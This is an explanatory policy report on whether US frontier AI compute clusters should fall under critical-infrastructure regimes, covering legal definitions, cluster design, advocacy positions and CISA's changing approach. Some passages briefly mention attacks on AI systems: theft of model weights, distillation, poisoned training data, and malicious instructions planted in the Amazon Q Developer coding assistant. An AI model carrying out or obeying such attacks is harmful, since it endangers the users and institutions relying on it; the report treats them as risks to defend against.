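# Whether frontier AI compute clusters should fall under critical-infrastructure regimes

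## What critical-infrastructure status means and what a frontier cluster is

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would most harm a country, such as its power grid, water supply, hospitals and payment networks. Many states have a critical-infrastructure regime, a special body of law under which officials identify these systems and then support their owners, place duties on them or intervene in how the systems run. Designation is the official act that brings a sector, a company or a single site under the regime. In 2026, American officials and campaigners argued over whether designation should extend to frontier clusters, the very large groups of linked AI chips on which companies train and run their most capable models.

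Wartime attacks on data centres have made the question more pressing. In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. All three served general cloud customers. On 8 October, a Ukrainian drone strike started a fire and halted operations at a Yandex data centre in Sasovo, Russia, which housed two of the company's AI supercomputers, according to a Reuters report cited in the Police1 opinion article *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*.

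Washington had begun to act before the second attack. In June a presidential memorandum directed agencies to protect frontier models, and the data centres that power them, from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). In August the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) went further in *The Invisible Backbone*, calling on the President to make AI a critical-infrastructure sector. In November outages hit Microsoft, Chase Bank, air traffic control and the National Security Agency. The Secretary of State said there was no information linking the outages to one another or to an attacker (Associated Press, 2026, *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans*). The outages raised political tensions, but they are not evidence about AI clusters.

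### The American definition and the sixteen sectors

The usual starting point is the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act, which Congress passed in October 2001 as part of the USA PATRIOT Act. The act (42 U.S.C. 5195c) defines critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United ..." that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, national economic security, public health or safety, or any combination of these.

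This test depends only on the consequences of losing an asset, not on who owns it or how likely an attack is. The wording therefore fits poorly with the theft of a model's weights, one of the attacks AI companies fear most. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Copying them could severely harm national security, but the cluster would keep running, so nothing would have been incapacitated or destroyed.

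*Critical Infrastructure* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) traces the wording to the counter-terrorism worries of its time, when officials sought to identify and harden the assets whose loss would cripple the country. Officials have since given more weight to functions, trying to make each asset matter less by building in redundancy (spare equipment or sites that take over when something fails) and planning for breakdowns. Officials applying the older approach to AI would ask which buildings to guard, while those applying the newer one would ask whether a hospital or a bank could keep operating if any one of those buildings went offline.

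The definition alone does not give any company a status or a duty. The American system groups critical infrastructure into sectors, each a collection of assets and networks that serve a common function, such as energy, water or financial services. Presidents organise the 16 sectors by directive. Each has a Sector Risk Management Agency, the federal agency that leads the government's work with companies in that sector. The Department of Energy fills this role for energy, and the Treasury for finance. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates work across all the sectors and leads eight of them itself, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). Designating AI would therefore mean either adding a seventeenth sector, for which CISA has proposed a four-part test, or writing AI explicitly into an existing one.

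The government also identifies individual critical sites, though with less success. In 2006 an inspector general found that the Department of Homeland Security's database of key assets had grown from 160 entries to 77,069 in three years and included petting zoos. Congress responded in 2007 by requiring a classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the nation. By May 2021 that list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top level. Officials judge nominations by potential deaths, economic loss, the length of any mass evacuation and harm to national security. A frontier cluster would have to qualify on economic loss and national security, since its failure would not cause a mass evacuation. The value of being listed is doubtful anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service, CISA and others told government auditors in 2022 that the results were of little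 use.

### Support, duties, powers and privileges

Much of the disagreement over designation comes from people meaning different things by it. A regime can bring any combination of support, duties, state powers and privileges.

In the United States, sector status mainly gives companies access to government support. Johnson lists incident response, help in keeping operations going, cybersecurity software and real-time threat intelligence, often free of charge. Participation is voluntary. The amount of support depends on how much the government puts in, which has varied. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the arrangements that had let companies and officials discuss weaknesses in confidence since 2006, and a year later the Congressional Research Service could report only that a replacement was under consideration. By late November 2026 the White House was rebuilding CISA's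 workforce, and the agency had added more than 200 people and expected to add over 400 more, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*.

Duties include security baselines (minimum standards for operators) and incident reports. In the United States these duties come from other statutes, but some of those statutes use the sector list to decide whom they bind, so designation can create duties indirectly. The main example is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Once its rules are in force, covered organisations must report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. Brown, Brown and White (2026) explain in *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* that companies have to work out whether they operate in one of the 16 sectors to know whether the rules will bind them. They expected the final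 rules in the autumn.

State powers let the government give an operator binding directions or intervene directly. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act allows both in a serious cyber incident, with intervention as a last resort. In the United States, designating a sector as critical infrastructure gives the government no general power of that kind.

Privileges are advantages over other users of land and electricity, chiefly faster permits and priority for power when it runs short. These too depend on separate legislation. A bill that the US Senate passed by 62 votes to 33 would speed up approval of several kinds of energy project, which would help anyone who needs a lot of electricity. It would also make data centres that need more than 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of expanding the grid, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*.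 The bill distinguishes sites by their demand for electricity, not by critical-infrastructure status.

Election infrastructure shows that some of the four can exist without the others. In January 2017 the Department of Homeland Security designated polling places, voter registration databases and voting machines as part of the existing government facilities sector. State and county officials who asked for help got priority for security scans and threat warnings. The designation gave the department no authority to make a county replace its machines and imposed no new federal security standard on counties. In 2025 CISA stopped funding the election officials' information-sharing centre, although the designation remained in place.

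By contrast, large electric grid operators must follow binding cybersecurity standards or pay fines, and the Secretary of Energy can give them orders in a grid emergency that the President has declared. Those duties and powers come from energy statutes that Congress passed in 2005 and 2015, not from the grid's sector status. People who have the grid in mind will take "designate AI" as a call for rules and emergency orders, while people thinking of elections will take it as an offer of free advice. ARI asks the President for the designation and separately asks Congress for authority to set security baselines.

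### Inside a frontier cluster

A frontier cluster is built from chips, usually graphics processors or similar accelerators that do very many simple multiplications at once. Operators pack the chips into racks, and one common rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation holds 72 of them and draws roughly 120 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred American homes. Very fast links inside each rack let its chips work almost as a single machine, and a second network of switches and optical fibre joins thousands of racks. That second network distinguishes a cluster from a warehouse full of computers, because chips training a large model must constantly exchange results.

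Nearly all the electricity a cluster uses becomes heat. Air alone cannot remove it at this density, so operators run liquid past the chips to carry the heat to chillers or cooling towers outside. A cluster also needs its own substation, and sometimes its own generators. A failure in any of these cooling or power systems can stop the computation, but operators do not always pay for redundancy. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had left out on-site generation and battery-backed supplies for the AI chips at its Atlanta site because the local grid was reliable enough.

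*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre in operation. Epoch AI is a research institute that estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. It put the capacity of Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor and 47 times the threshold in the Senate bill. At around two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that is enough for roughly half a million chips, though the power per chip changes with every generation of hardware.

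A cluster can be spread across more than one site. xAI placed gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Microsoft has connected its Atlanta site to another in Wisconsin by dedicated fibre, so both can work on the same training job. A law that designates "a facility" would have to specify whether that means the halls that hold the chips, the power plant that feeds them, or two sites several hundred miles apart that operate as one computer.

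Ownership is even harder to pin down. At Colossus 2, one company built the site and trains its own models there, but more often several companies share the work. At the campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, the developer Crusoe built the data centres, Oracle leased them and installed the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing power. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a campus in Indiana that belongs to Amazon, one of the hyperscalers (the companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale). In such arrangements, the landlord controls the gates and the cooling plant, and the cloud company controls the machines. The AI developer decides what runs on them and controls access to the model weights, which for many purposes are the most valuable thing in the building. A regime that places legal duties only on "the operator" could therefore miss the party whose conduct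 matters most.

### Training and inference

Clusters do two kinds of work. The first, training, is the long computation that produces a model. Each group of chips runs the unfinished model on a portion of the data and calculates how the weights should change to reduce the error. The groups then pool their calculations over the network, every copy of the model gets the same new weights, and the cycle repeats, which can go on for weeks or months. Because the groups wait for one another at each step, a single faulty chip or cable can stall the whole job. Operators therefore save a checkpoint at intervals, which is a copy of the run's state from which they can resume. If the power fails, they lose the work done since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart.

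Inference is running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. It needs far fewer chips at a time than training. A large model fits on a rack or less, and the operator runs many copies side by side, each handling its own requests. When one copy fails, the others keep running, and the operator can redirect the traffic if there are spare chips that already hold the weights. When a whole site fails and there is no spare capacity, customers notice within seconds.

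A continuity duty, which is a legal duty to keep a service running or restore it quickly, has an obvious meaning for inference but much less for training, since nobody outside the company relies on a half-trained model from one hour to the next. However, the same chips can do both. An operator can train a model on a cluster in spring, serve customers from it in summer and divide it between the two in autumn, all by changing software. Even a single training job can include inference. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, the model attempts tasks, which is itself inference, then a program grades the attempts and the weights shift towards what worked. A designation based on what a site was doing on the day of the decision could be out of date within a month.

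### The position in December 2026

The United States still appears to have 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, none of them for AI or data centres. Brown and colleagues gave that number on 2 September, and no announcement of a seventeenth has surfaced since. CISA's leadership has not been pressing for one. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, treats AI as a capability that rests on infrastructure, and said that the things that make AI work, including data centres and communications, are "probably critical". He also said that the agency was shifting its focus from broad sectors to the particular systems an enemy would most want to hit, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, which was online by late July. If that shift holds, a large cluster might gain priority without a new sector, and campaigners for a seventeenth would be trying to expand a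 system that CISA is coming to rely on less.

Which agency would lead is also unsettled. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported on 2 November that the task force did not include CISA, and that experts expected it to struggle with infrastructure operators as a result. By contrast, the SECURE IT Act, a House bill from the same month, would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's role, through CISA, as Sector Risk Management Agency for information technology (ExecutiveGov, *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). Of the existing sectors, information technology is the one AI companies would most naturally fall under.

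In August, the White House dropped data centres from its list of critical and emerging technologies, which agencies consult on export controls, foreign investment and research budgets. That list is separate from the list of critical-infrastructure sectors. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* connects the change to a policy of not spending public money where private investors already do. According to WilmerHale, American data centres are already subject to federal reviews of foreign investment, export controls on chips and the Justice Department's data-security rules. The United Kingdom went further, designating data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024.

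ARI and its allies want the United States to designate AI, including compute, as critical infrastructure, with its own lead agency and standards. Others would use narrower tools, such as security requirements for model weights or reporting rules for the largest operators, without changing their general status. Opponents would deny frontier clusters any protected status because it could give public help and privileges to a few very rich companies and make it harder for a government to restrain them.

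## The case for designating AI compute

The argument for designation begins with the spread of AI through essential institutions. Government offices, the armed forces, banks and power companies use tools built on a small number of large models owned by a handful of companies. An attacker who disabled or corrupted one of these models could harm many industries at once. AI companies have commercial reasons to guard their own secrets, but ARI argues that each company protects only itself and that none can hold off a hostile state alone. On this view, the government has to defend AI as a whole, and the country becomes more dependent on systems it has not protected with each month of delay.

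Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the report for ARI, measure AI against a four-part test. CISA proposed it in 2021, after Congress ordered a review of the sector list, to help officials decide which industries to add. A new sector should meet these conditions:

1. It is a collection of assets, systems or networks that provide a common function to the economy, government or society.
2. Its disruption would have a debilitating effect on national security, economic security, public health or safety.
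3. Existing laws, policies and institutions do not adequately manage the risks across the sector.
4. The sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

ARI concludes that AI meets all four, but most of its evidence concerns AI in general, and frontier clusters are only one part of that.

### A common function

ARI defines the AI sector as every organisation, facility and technology whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. This includes the developers and their model weights, the data centres, the companies that design and make the chips, and the platforms that deliver finished models to customers. Power plants and fibre stay in their existing sectors unless they were built for AI or have become an inherent part of running it.

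A frontier cluster clearly belongs in a sector defined this way. The definition also covers clusters that extend beyond a single site, since it would include both the turbines that power Colossus 2 and the fibre between Microsoft's sites.

It is harder to identify a function that all parts of the AI sector share. A chip factory and a chatbot service contribute to the same product, but losing the factory would delay clusters due in a year or two, while losing the service would interrupt work immediately. Existing sectors are mixed too, so breadth alone does not disqualify AI, but evidence about one part of the sector may be of little use in assessing another.

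The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), from a Washington think tank on national security, proposes a narrower definition. It would create a seventeenth critical-infrastructure sector containing only AI data centres above the size threshold in Executive Order 14318, a 2025 order on data-centre permits. This would cover the largest sites and leave out chip factories. It may also leave out a developer that only rents computing power, as OpenAI does at Abilene.

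### Who relies on AI now

The most serious evidence of reliance is military. In 2026 Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of War, made Palantir's AI system, the Maven Smart System, a programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the defence budget. His directive allows for its eventual use throughout the forces' command and control. ARI also cites newspaper reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the campaign in Iran and in the raid that captured Venezuela's former president. In Iran, AI tools working on classified data helped to pick targets in real time. The details of the Venezuelan case remain secret.

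A commander who loses such a tool during an operation could lose time and perhaps lives, which comes close to the debilitating effect the law describes. It is less clear that the forces rely on the largest commercial clusters. Classified work normally runs on separate, government-approved computers, which need not be large to run a finished model. If an enemy destroyed the site where a developer trained a model, the military's copy would keep working, but the forces would wait longer for the next version.

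Civilian agencies use AI widely, but often in ways that have little to do with frontier models. According to ARI, the Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications, and the Department of Transportation uses it to predict flight delays. Predicting flight delays does not require a cluster of half a million chips. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64 per cent of federal employees reported using AI applications daily or several times a week, but the survey did not measure what those employees would do if the applications stopped working.

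A more telling figure comes from the American Security Project, which counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the public sector, where the system's output is the main basis for a decision with significant effects on citizens or national security. It also reports that over half of agencies are adopting AI agents, which act without waiting for a person. (Its claim that more than 90 per cent of federal workers use AI or plan to is unreliable, because the source is a Google post whose title gives nearly 90 per cent of federal *agencies*.) But even the high-impact count measures the harm a wrong answer could do, rather than the harm of having no answer. A benefits office might wrongly refuse thousands of people on the advice of a faulty model, yet get through a week without the model by working more slowly.

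Banks would miss their oldest uses of AI first. The Treasury reported in 2024 that financial institutions had relied on AI to detect fraud for more than a decade. If those systems failed, losses to fraud could rise within hours. But systems that old predate frontier clusters and ran without them. The same is true of the machine-learning tools that power companies have long used to analyse sensor and meter readings. Generative AI is now also entering grid planning and operations, where Department of Energy researchers have warned that its outputs can vary unpredictably.

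Reliance on recent large models looks deepest in software development. In a 2025 survey that ARI cites, 51 per cent of professional developers used AI tools every day. Microsoft's chief executive estimated that AI wrote about 30 per cent of the company's code, and GitHub put the share at 46 per cent for users of its Copilot tool. ARI warns in a footnote that both companies have a commercial interest in high estimates. If the coding tools went offline, programs already written with their help would keep running, but new software and security fixes would arrive more slowly, which could matter a great deal during a cyberattack.

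### From use to dependence

Nearly all of this evidence measures the number of users. Showing dependence would require knowing whether staff could still do the work by hand without the tool, how long they could keep it up, and whether another company's model could take over. A 2025 study by MIT researchers, cited in another of ARI's footnotes, gives a reason for caution. Of the organisations surveyed, 60 per cent had evaluated enterprise AI tools, but only 5 per cent had put one into production, though that share has probably risen since.

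Concentration strengthens the argument, because many modest dependencies can add up to a serious one if they all run through the same few models. ARI cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many institutions use the same model and so tend to fail together. ARI also describes a near miss in July 2025, when an attacker slipped malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, and Amazon distributed the altered version through a widely used marketplace. The tool had 964,000 installations, and the instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

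That case supports the fear that one fault could reach very many users. It is weak evidence for protecting clusters, because the attacker altered an add-on to programmers' software and did not need to touch a data centre. The same is largely true of an example in CyberScoop's *Why data centers now belong on the critical infrastructure list*, an opinion article by Grant Geyer of the security company Claroty. The medical-device maker Stryker reportedly halted production worldwide after attackers used its own Microsoft administration software to wipe thousands of machines. As far as the article shows, the data centres behind that software were working normally.

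The case for acting early depends more on how AI is likely to be used in the future. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI gradually to displace the workers who could otherwise step in when it fails. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, exposing themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They argue that precautions are cheaper before an industry has reorganized around a technology.

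The government is also encouraging this reliance. Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*, reported on plans by Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to use AI to help secure critical infrastructure. Cairncross also urged chief executives to monitor how their companies use AI. A government that promotes dependence on a service has some duty to plan for its failure, even if nobody can yet measure the dependence. This duty seems a better reason for designation than any of the surveys, though it leaves open how much of the planning should happen at the cluster and how much at the utility that buys the service.

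### Continuity of compute

The American Security Project bases its whole argument on "continuity of compute", its term for keeping AI data centres operating through attacks and accidents. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan directed agencies and infrastructure operators to bring AI into their daily work. As they hand decisions to systems that act without a person, an outage at a data centre also interrupts the public functions those systems carry out. The Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres in March 2026 showed that a state at war will attack such buildings.

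Keeping AI services running through a failure requires spare capacity. In a fully fault-tolerant design, the operator duplicates everything, including the power supply, cooling and AI chips. To survive a regional disaster, the operator also needs a second site, possibly hundreds of miles away. The American Security Project estimates that about 1 per cent of capacity in American data centres is available, so a customer whose site failed would have few alternatives. To add capacity, it calls for at least $500 billion of investment in AI compute by 2030 beyond what forecasters already expect. It also calls for $2 billion for cyber and physical defences.

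More construction would not by itself produce more redundancy. As long as demand exceeds supply, companies that add chips will rent them out or train on them, so the industry will grow but still have little spare capacity. Capacity will stay spare only if somebody pays to keep it idle or has a legal duty to do so, and sector status doesn't provide that funding or impose that duty.

The evidence of reliance is strongest for federal agencies, but a continuity rule already covers them. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers of high-impact services to maintain redundancy. The American Security Project acknowledges this and sees the gap in private companies and state governments, whose AI services have no equivalent protection. Its argument is sound in principle for those users, but their dependence on frontier models is the hardest to establish.

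### The gap in existing rules

ARI argues that no federal body has as much authority over AI's risks as the current use of AI requires. It also considers those risks unlike any in the existing sectors. Its examples are the poisoning of training data, the theft of weights, the concentration of foundation models, and distillation, in which an outsider repeatedly queries a model and trains an imitation on the answers. This is how it distinguishes AI from space systems, which the White House declined to make a sector in 2024.

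Some of these dangers do not threaten the cluster itself. An attacker can distil a model through the public connection that paying customers use, and guards at the site would not prevent it. The American Security Project has found gaps in the rules for securing the sites. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone who can enter an AI data centre. FedRAMP's physical security rules cover sites that host federal systems, but not most private infrastructure operators. Operators have no general duty to report intrusions, so officials cannot tell how often they happen. These gaps matter as much at a training site as at one that serves customers.

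Supporters of stronger protection disagree about the current status of data centres. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the think tank New America, treats them as already part of critical infrastructure under National Security Memorandum 22, the 2024 directive that sets out the sectors. The American Security Project says the data-centre industry has no designation under the memorandum. It is right about that, but it also observes that AI data centres fall under several existing sectors with different lead agencies. If so, its statement that no agency is responsible goes too far, and the problem may instead be that responsibility is split among too many agencies.

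ARI also wants designation to bring AI companies under the 2022 incident reporting act. As Brown and colleagues explain, CISA's draft rules would already cover any organisation in one of the 16 sectors that exceeds a small-business size limit, along with some smaller ones. CISA estimated that more than 300,000 organisations would qualify. A hyperscaler would very probably qualify as an information technology company. It is less certain whether the rules would cover a specialist AI developer, or a landlord that owns the data halls and leases out everything inside. Designation would remove that doubt, which is useful but a much smaller change than introducing reporting duties where none existed.

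Lee sees the gap differently and does not ask for a new sector. Lee worries most that intruders will steal model weights and training data. The technical defences against such theft are broadly known, and the research organisation RAND has set out five levels of security for model weights, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. But companies lack sufficient reason to pay for the higher levels. Lee therefore proposes fines for weak security, and tax breaks, federal land and government contracts for operators that meet high standards. A January 2025 order required companies to submit security proposals if they wanted to build AI data centres on federal land, but President Trump revoked it that July.

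The disagreement matters for the test's third condition. A voluntary sector programme would help if AI companies are insecure because they lack information and a point of contact in government, as ARI mostly argues. But if they are insecure because security costs more than it earns them, it would change little until Congress added funding or penalties.

### What designation should deliver

ARI wants a presidential memorandum followed by legislation. The main measures differ in how far the President could go alone.

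| Measure | Intended effect | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | One Sector Risk Management Agency coordinates with companies and across government | Designation by the President |
| Incident reporting | AI companies report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments | Designation and final rules under the 2022 act |
| List of systemically important entities | Officials give the most important AI companies priority for help and security standards | Selection by officials after designation |
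| Intelligence sharing | Intelligence agencies assess threats to AI and pass findings to companies where the law allows | A presidential direction |
| Enforceable security baselines | A task force audits physical, cyber and personnel security, and binding standards follow | Legislation |

Intelligence sharing is the most persuasive reason to designate frontier clusters. Government agencies can learn of a foreign service's plans in ways that no company can, and a warning is useful to the operator of any large site, whatever it computes. Minimum security requirements would do most to change how operators behave, but designation cannot supply them. The lead agency for election infrastructure has gone years without the power to set such requirements, although the American Security Project writes as though lead agencies have that power by virtue of their role.

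Not all supporters of designation want it to create regulatory power. SC Media's opinion column *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* endorses ARI's call but opposes using designation as a "regulatory hammer". It favours flexible goals and quick recovery after a breach over checklists. A company could welcome that kind of designation and still object strongly to ARI's baselines.

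Supporters also have not fully settled who should lead. ARI's recommendation does not specify which agency. Maksimov told Johnson that CISA made the most sense because it can coordinate across departments. However, McKay (2026) reported in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that the agency has lost roughly a third of its workforce under President Trump. In October, CISA issued plans for the years to 2030 that cover AI as a technology to assess and deploy and as a source of new threats, according to ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026). Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects frontier models to come under some critical-infrastructure sector eventually. He predicted a turf war in which the Commerce and Treasury departments would also have claims.

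The American Security Project proposes a permanent body, led by CISA, to coordinate the agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and AI data centres. The agencies would have to map how these systems depend on one another and run joint exercises against mock attackers. This would suit a frontier cluster, whose operator may deal with a water utility, a grid company and a fibre owner that never deal with each other. ARI also hopes the lead agency could coordinate financing, streamlined permits and the use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct industrial production for national defence. The programme would then help companies build clusters as well as protect them.

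### From the sector to the training site

The case is weakest where it moves from the AI sector to its parts. Even if ARI is right that disrupting the whole sector would be debilitating, disrupting one part of it might not be. Almost all the evidence of reliance concerns soldiers, officials and programmers who use finished models, and a site that only trains models has no such users.

ARI has a reasonable defence, since no sector consists entirely of vital assets. The commercial facilities sector, for example, includes large retailers. Officials could designate AI broadly and then use the list of systemically important entities to identify the vital parts. ARI proposes that CISA and the standards institute classify AI systems by how advanced they are, what people will use them for, which sector deploys them, and how they could affect health, safety and security. A training cluster scores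 highly on the first criterion, but its score on the others depends entirely on a model it has not yet produced.

The direct evidence about training is thin. ARI notes that losing 0.1 per cent of the data packets on a cluster's network can stall a training run, a figure it takes from a blog post. The developer would lose time and money, but the public would not notice if the run could restart from a recent checkpoint. Poisoned training data is more serious, because a hidden flaw could pass into every service built on the model. A review of 74 studies also found that people tend to check a machine's advice less carefully than they should. However, protecting against poisoning requires inspecting the data and testing the finished model, and a duty to keep the cluster running would not require either.

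A very large training cluster can upset the electricity grid, whatever it is computing. If protective equipment disconnects several sites at once, the sudden fall in demand can destabilise a region's supply. Data centres have disconnected unexpectedly from the eastern and Texan grids, and the incidents led the industry to change how it models and monitors such large loads. The American Security Project adds that an attacker who controlled a cluster's workload could swing demand by more than 100 megawatts at a single facility. This is a strong reason for grid rules that bind big consumers of power, but it applies equally to those that do no computing, such as aluminium smelters.

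The best argument for including training sites may be that they could serve as a reserve, though neither ARI nor the American Security Project makes it. In an emergency, when almost no other capacity is free, the operator could switch a training cluster to inference. The cluster would need to hold, in advance, the weights of the models that hospitals or the armed forces relied on, possibly including a competitor's, and its network connections would have to be able to carry the traffic. Rules would also have to be in place for who can order a company to interrupt its most expensive project and who pays.

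## The case for narrower tools

Some officials and security specialists accept that certain clusters need protection but doubt that creating a seventeenth critical-infrastructure sector is the way to protect them. They would rather use the existing sectors, focus on the few systems that matter most, or offer companies land and power in return for better security. Their doubts are partly about AI and partly about CISA, which would probably have to run the new sector.

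### The hearing of April 2026

On 29 April 2026, the cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on how the Department of Homeland Security should help protect data centres, telecommunications networks and space systems. The chairman, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, complained that the current framework leaves unclear which agency should study the risks to data centres, work with the industry or lead the response to an attack. When members asked how the government should protect these sites, some of the four witnesses said the answer might be a separate sector, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. Their written testimony gives that idea much less support.

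Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, asked Congress in writing to make space systems the seventeenth critical-infrastructure sector, with NASA as the lead agency (Montgomery, 2026). For data centres, he asked only that Congress require CISA to explain where they and cloud services fit now, since they fall partly under information technology and partly under communications. Congress could then judge whether they need more support. When asked, he went further and suggested a single sector for data centres and cloud providers, because their ownership overlaps. The written request is more considered, and it leaves open whether data centres need a new sector.

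Samuel Visner chairs the board of the Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where space companies share warnings about threats. His written testimony (Visner, 2026) is almost entirely about satellites and mentions data centres only as a service that companies may one day run in orbit. At the hearing, he agreed with Montgomery and called it "absolutely necessary" to find a way of treating data centres as critical infrastructure. Adding them to an existing sector could achieve this as well as creating a new one.

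Robert Mayer of USTelecom, which represents broadband companies, told members that data centres would benefit from working together in their own coordinating council. Companies in each sector deal with the government through such a council. One for data centres could sit inside the information technology sector, much as election infrastructure sits inside the government facilities sector. In writing, Mayer did not ask for a data-centre sector. On the supply chain for communications equipment, he urged Congress to align agencies' existing powers before adding overlapping requirements.

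The fourth witness, Scott Algeier, took no position on a separate sector. He runs the information technology industry's own sharing centre, which has a special interest group for data centres, and he said the government's discussions of critical infrastructure already included data centres. In his written testimony, Algeier said that a CISA team had begun to study how data centres and other systems depend on one another and wanted to meet his group, but the meetings never took place because the government shutdown put the team on furlough. CISA did not need a designation to start this work, and a designation would not have prevented the furlough.

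### Crown jewels instead of sectors

CISA's shift from broad sectors to particular systems would also narrow the question. Nick Andersen, its acting director, calls these systems the "crown jewels", meaning those whose loss would most harm public safety, the economy or national security.

Andersen's preference comes partly from an earlier failure. Section 9 of a 2013 executive order required officials to identify companies where a cyberattack could have catastrophic effects. In CyberScoop's *CISA is rethinking how it prioritizes risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), he complained that officials congratulated these companies on their status without telling them what made them important. He would start with a function that a company supports, identify the assets behind it, and agree with the company on how resilient those assets should be. In his example, the country needs the system that handles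 a large bank's bulk payments but can manage without the branch two blocks away.

This criticism also applies to ARI's proposed list of systemically important entities, since the list would single out whole companies. Andersen also cares less than ARI about which agency leads. In March, he said the government should not stick rigidly to its lead-agency designations when dealing with critical infrastructure, CyberScoop reported.

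At a frontier cluster, his method would begin with the users. If a hospital chain relied on an OpenAI model running at the Abilene campus, officials would ask OpenAI which service the hospitals use, Oracle which machines run it, and Crusoe which pumps and power lines keep those machines working. They could ignore the rest of the campus, including any halls that only train models. This fits the evidence better than designating the whole AI industry, because nearly all known reliance is on finished models. It also avoids a problem that the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, sees in current policy, under which almost anything can count as critical infrastructure. Mercatus considers the framework too vague and sprawling to use for regulating AI.

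However, the method may require more information than any one party has. A cloud company does not always know what its customers do with its machines, and a hospital is unlikely to know which site processes its requests. The results can also go out of date quickly, because an operator can move a service to another cluster in software. Officials would have to repeat the assessment regularly, or ask operators to tell them when an important service moves.

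The method also works better for disruption than for theft, because it is used to assess the harm an interruption would cause, and an unreleased model supports no public function. Officials could therefore give a training cluster a low priority even while a foreign intelligence service was trying hard to steal the weights stored there. Andersen's definition of a crown jewel includes national security, so officials could correct for this, but they would have to judge what the model could do if stolen, as well as who depends on it.

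Andersen's view of AI, reported by GovCIO Media, supports the same conclusion. He regards AI as a product of critical infrastructure and not a part of it. On that view, a cluster could qualify for attention as a building full of important machines, but the models on it would not. In September he spoke of AI mainly as a danger. Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*, reported that Andersen blamed the country's exposure to cyberattack on AI, outdated technology and past government mistakes. At the same conference Andersen said that the government cannot protect every system equally, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*.

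CISA's October strategy is consistent with this. Geller notes in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (2026) that it mentions AI only briefly. The agency plans to use infrastructure data to decide where its resources would do the most good. It also plans to lead national work on securing new technologies, including superintelligence, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026). That gives CISA a reason to deal with AI developers whether or not they belong to a critical-infrastructure sector.

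### Adding companies one at a time

In July, the Department of Homeland Security introduced the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience (ANCHOR-CI) to replace the confidential forum it had closed in March 2025. Matt Hayden, the former homeland security official, told Johnson that the programme lets CISA quickly call companies together to deal with a new threat. It also lets the agency's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

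This second power could achieve some of what ARI wants without a presidential decision. Membership of the information technology sector would give a specialist AI developer a lead agency and a council. It might also settle whether the 2022 reporting act covers such developers and the landlords of data halls. However, it is still untested whether adding a company through ANCHOR-CI counts under that law.

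Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, told Johnson it was an open question whether ANCHOR-CI would improve on the arrangements it replaced. He expects the government to eventually designate data centre operators and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But he sees little use in telling a new AI sector to function like the existing ones, because they work so differently from each other.

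Industry also had concerns before the launch. Algeier said in April that officials had not consulted companies on the new body, and he questioned whether CISA had enough people to run it. Mayer wanted a permanent forum with continuous contact and joint planning. The quick, ad hoc meetings that Hayden describes would help in an emergency but would do little for slower work, such as mapping which hospitals depend on which cluster.

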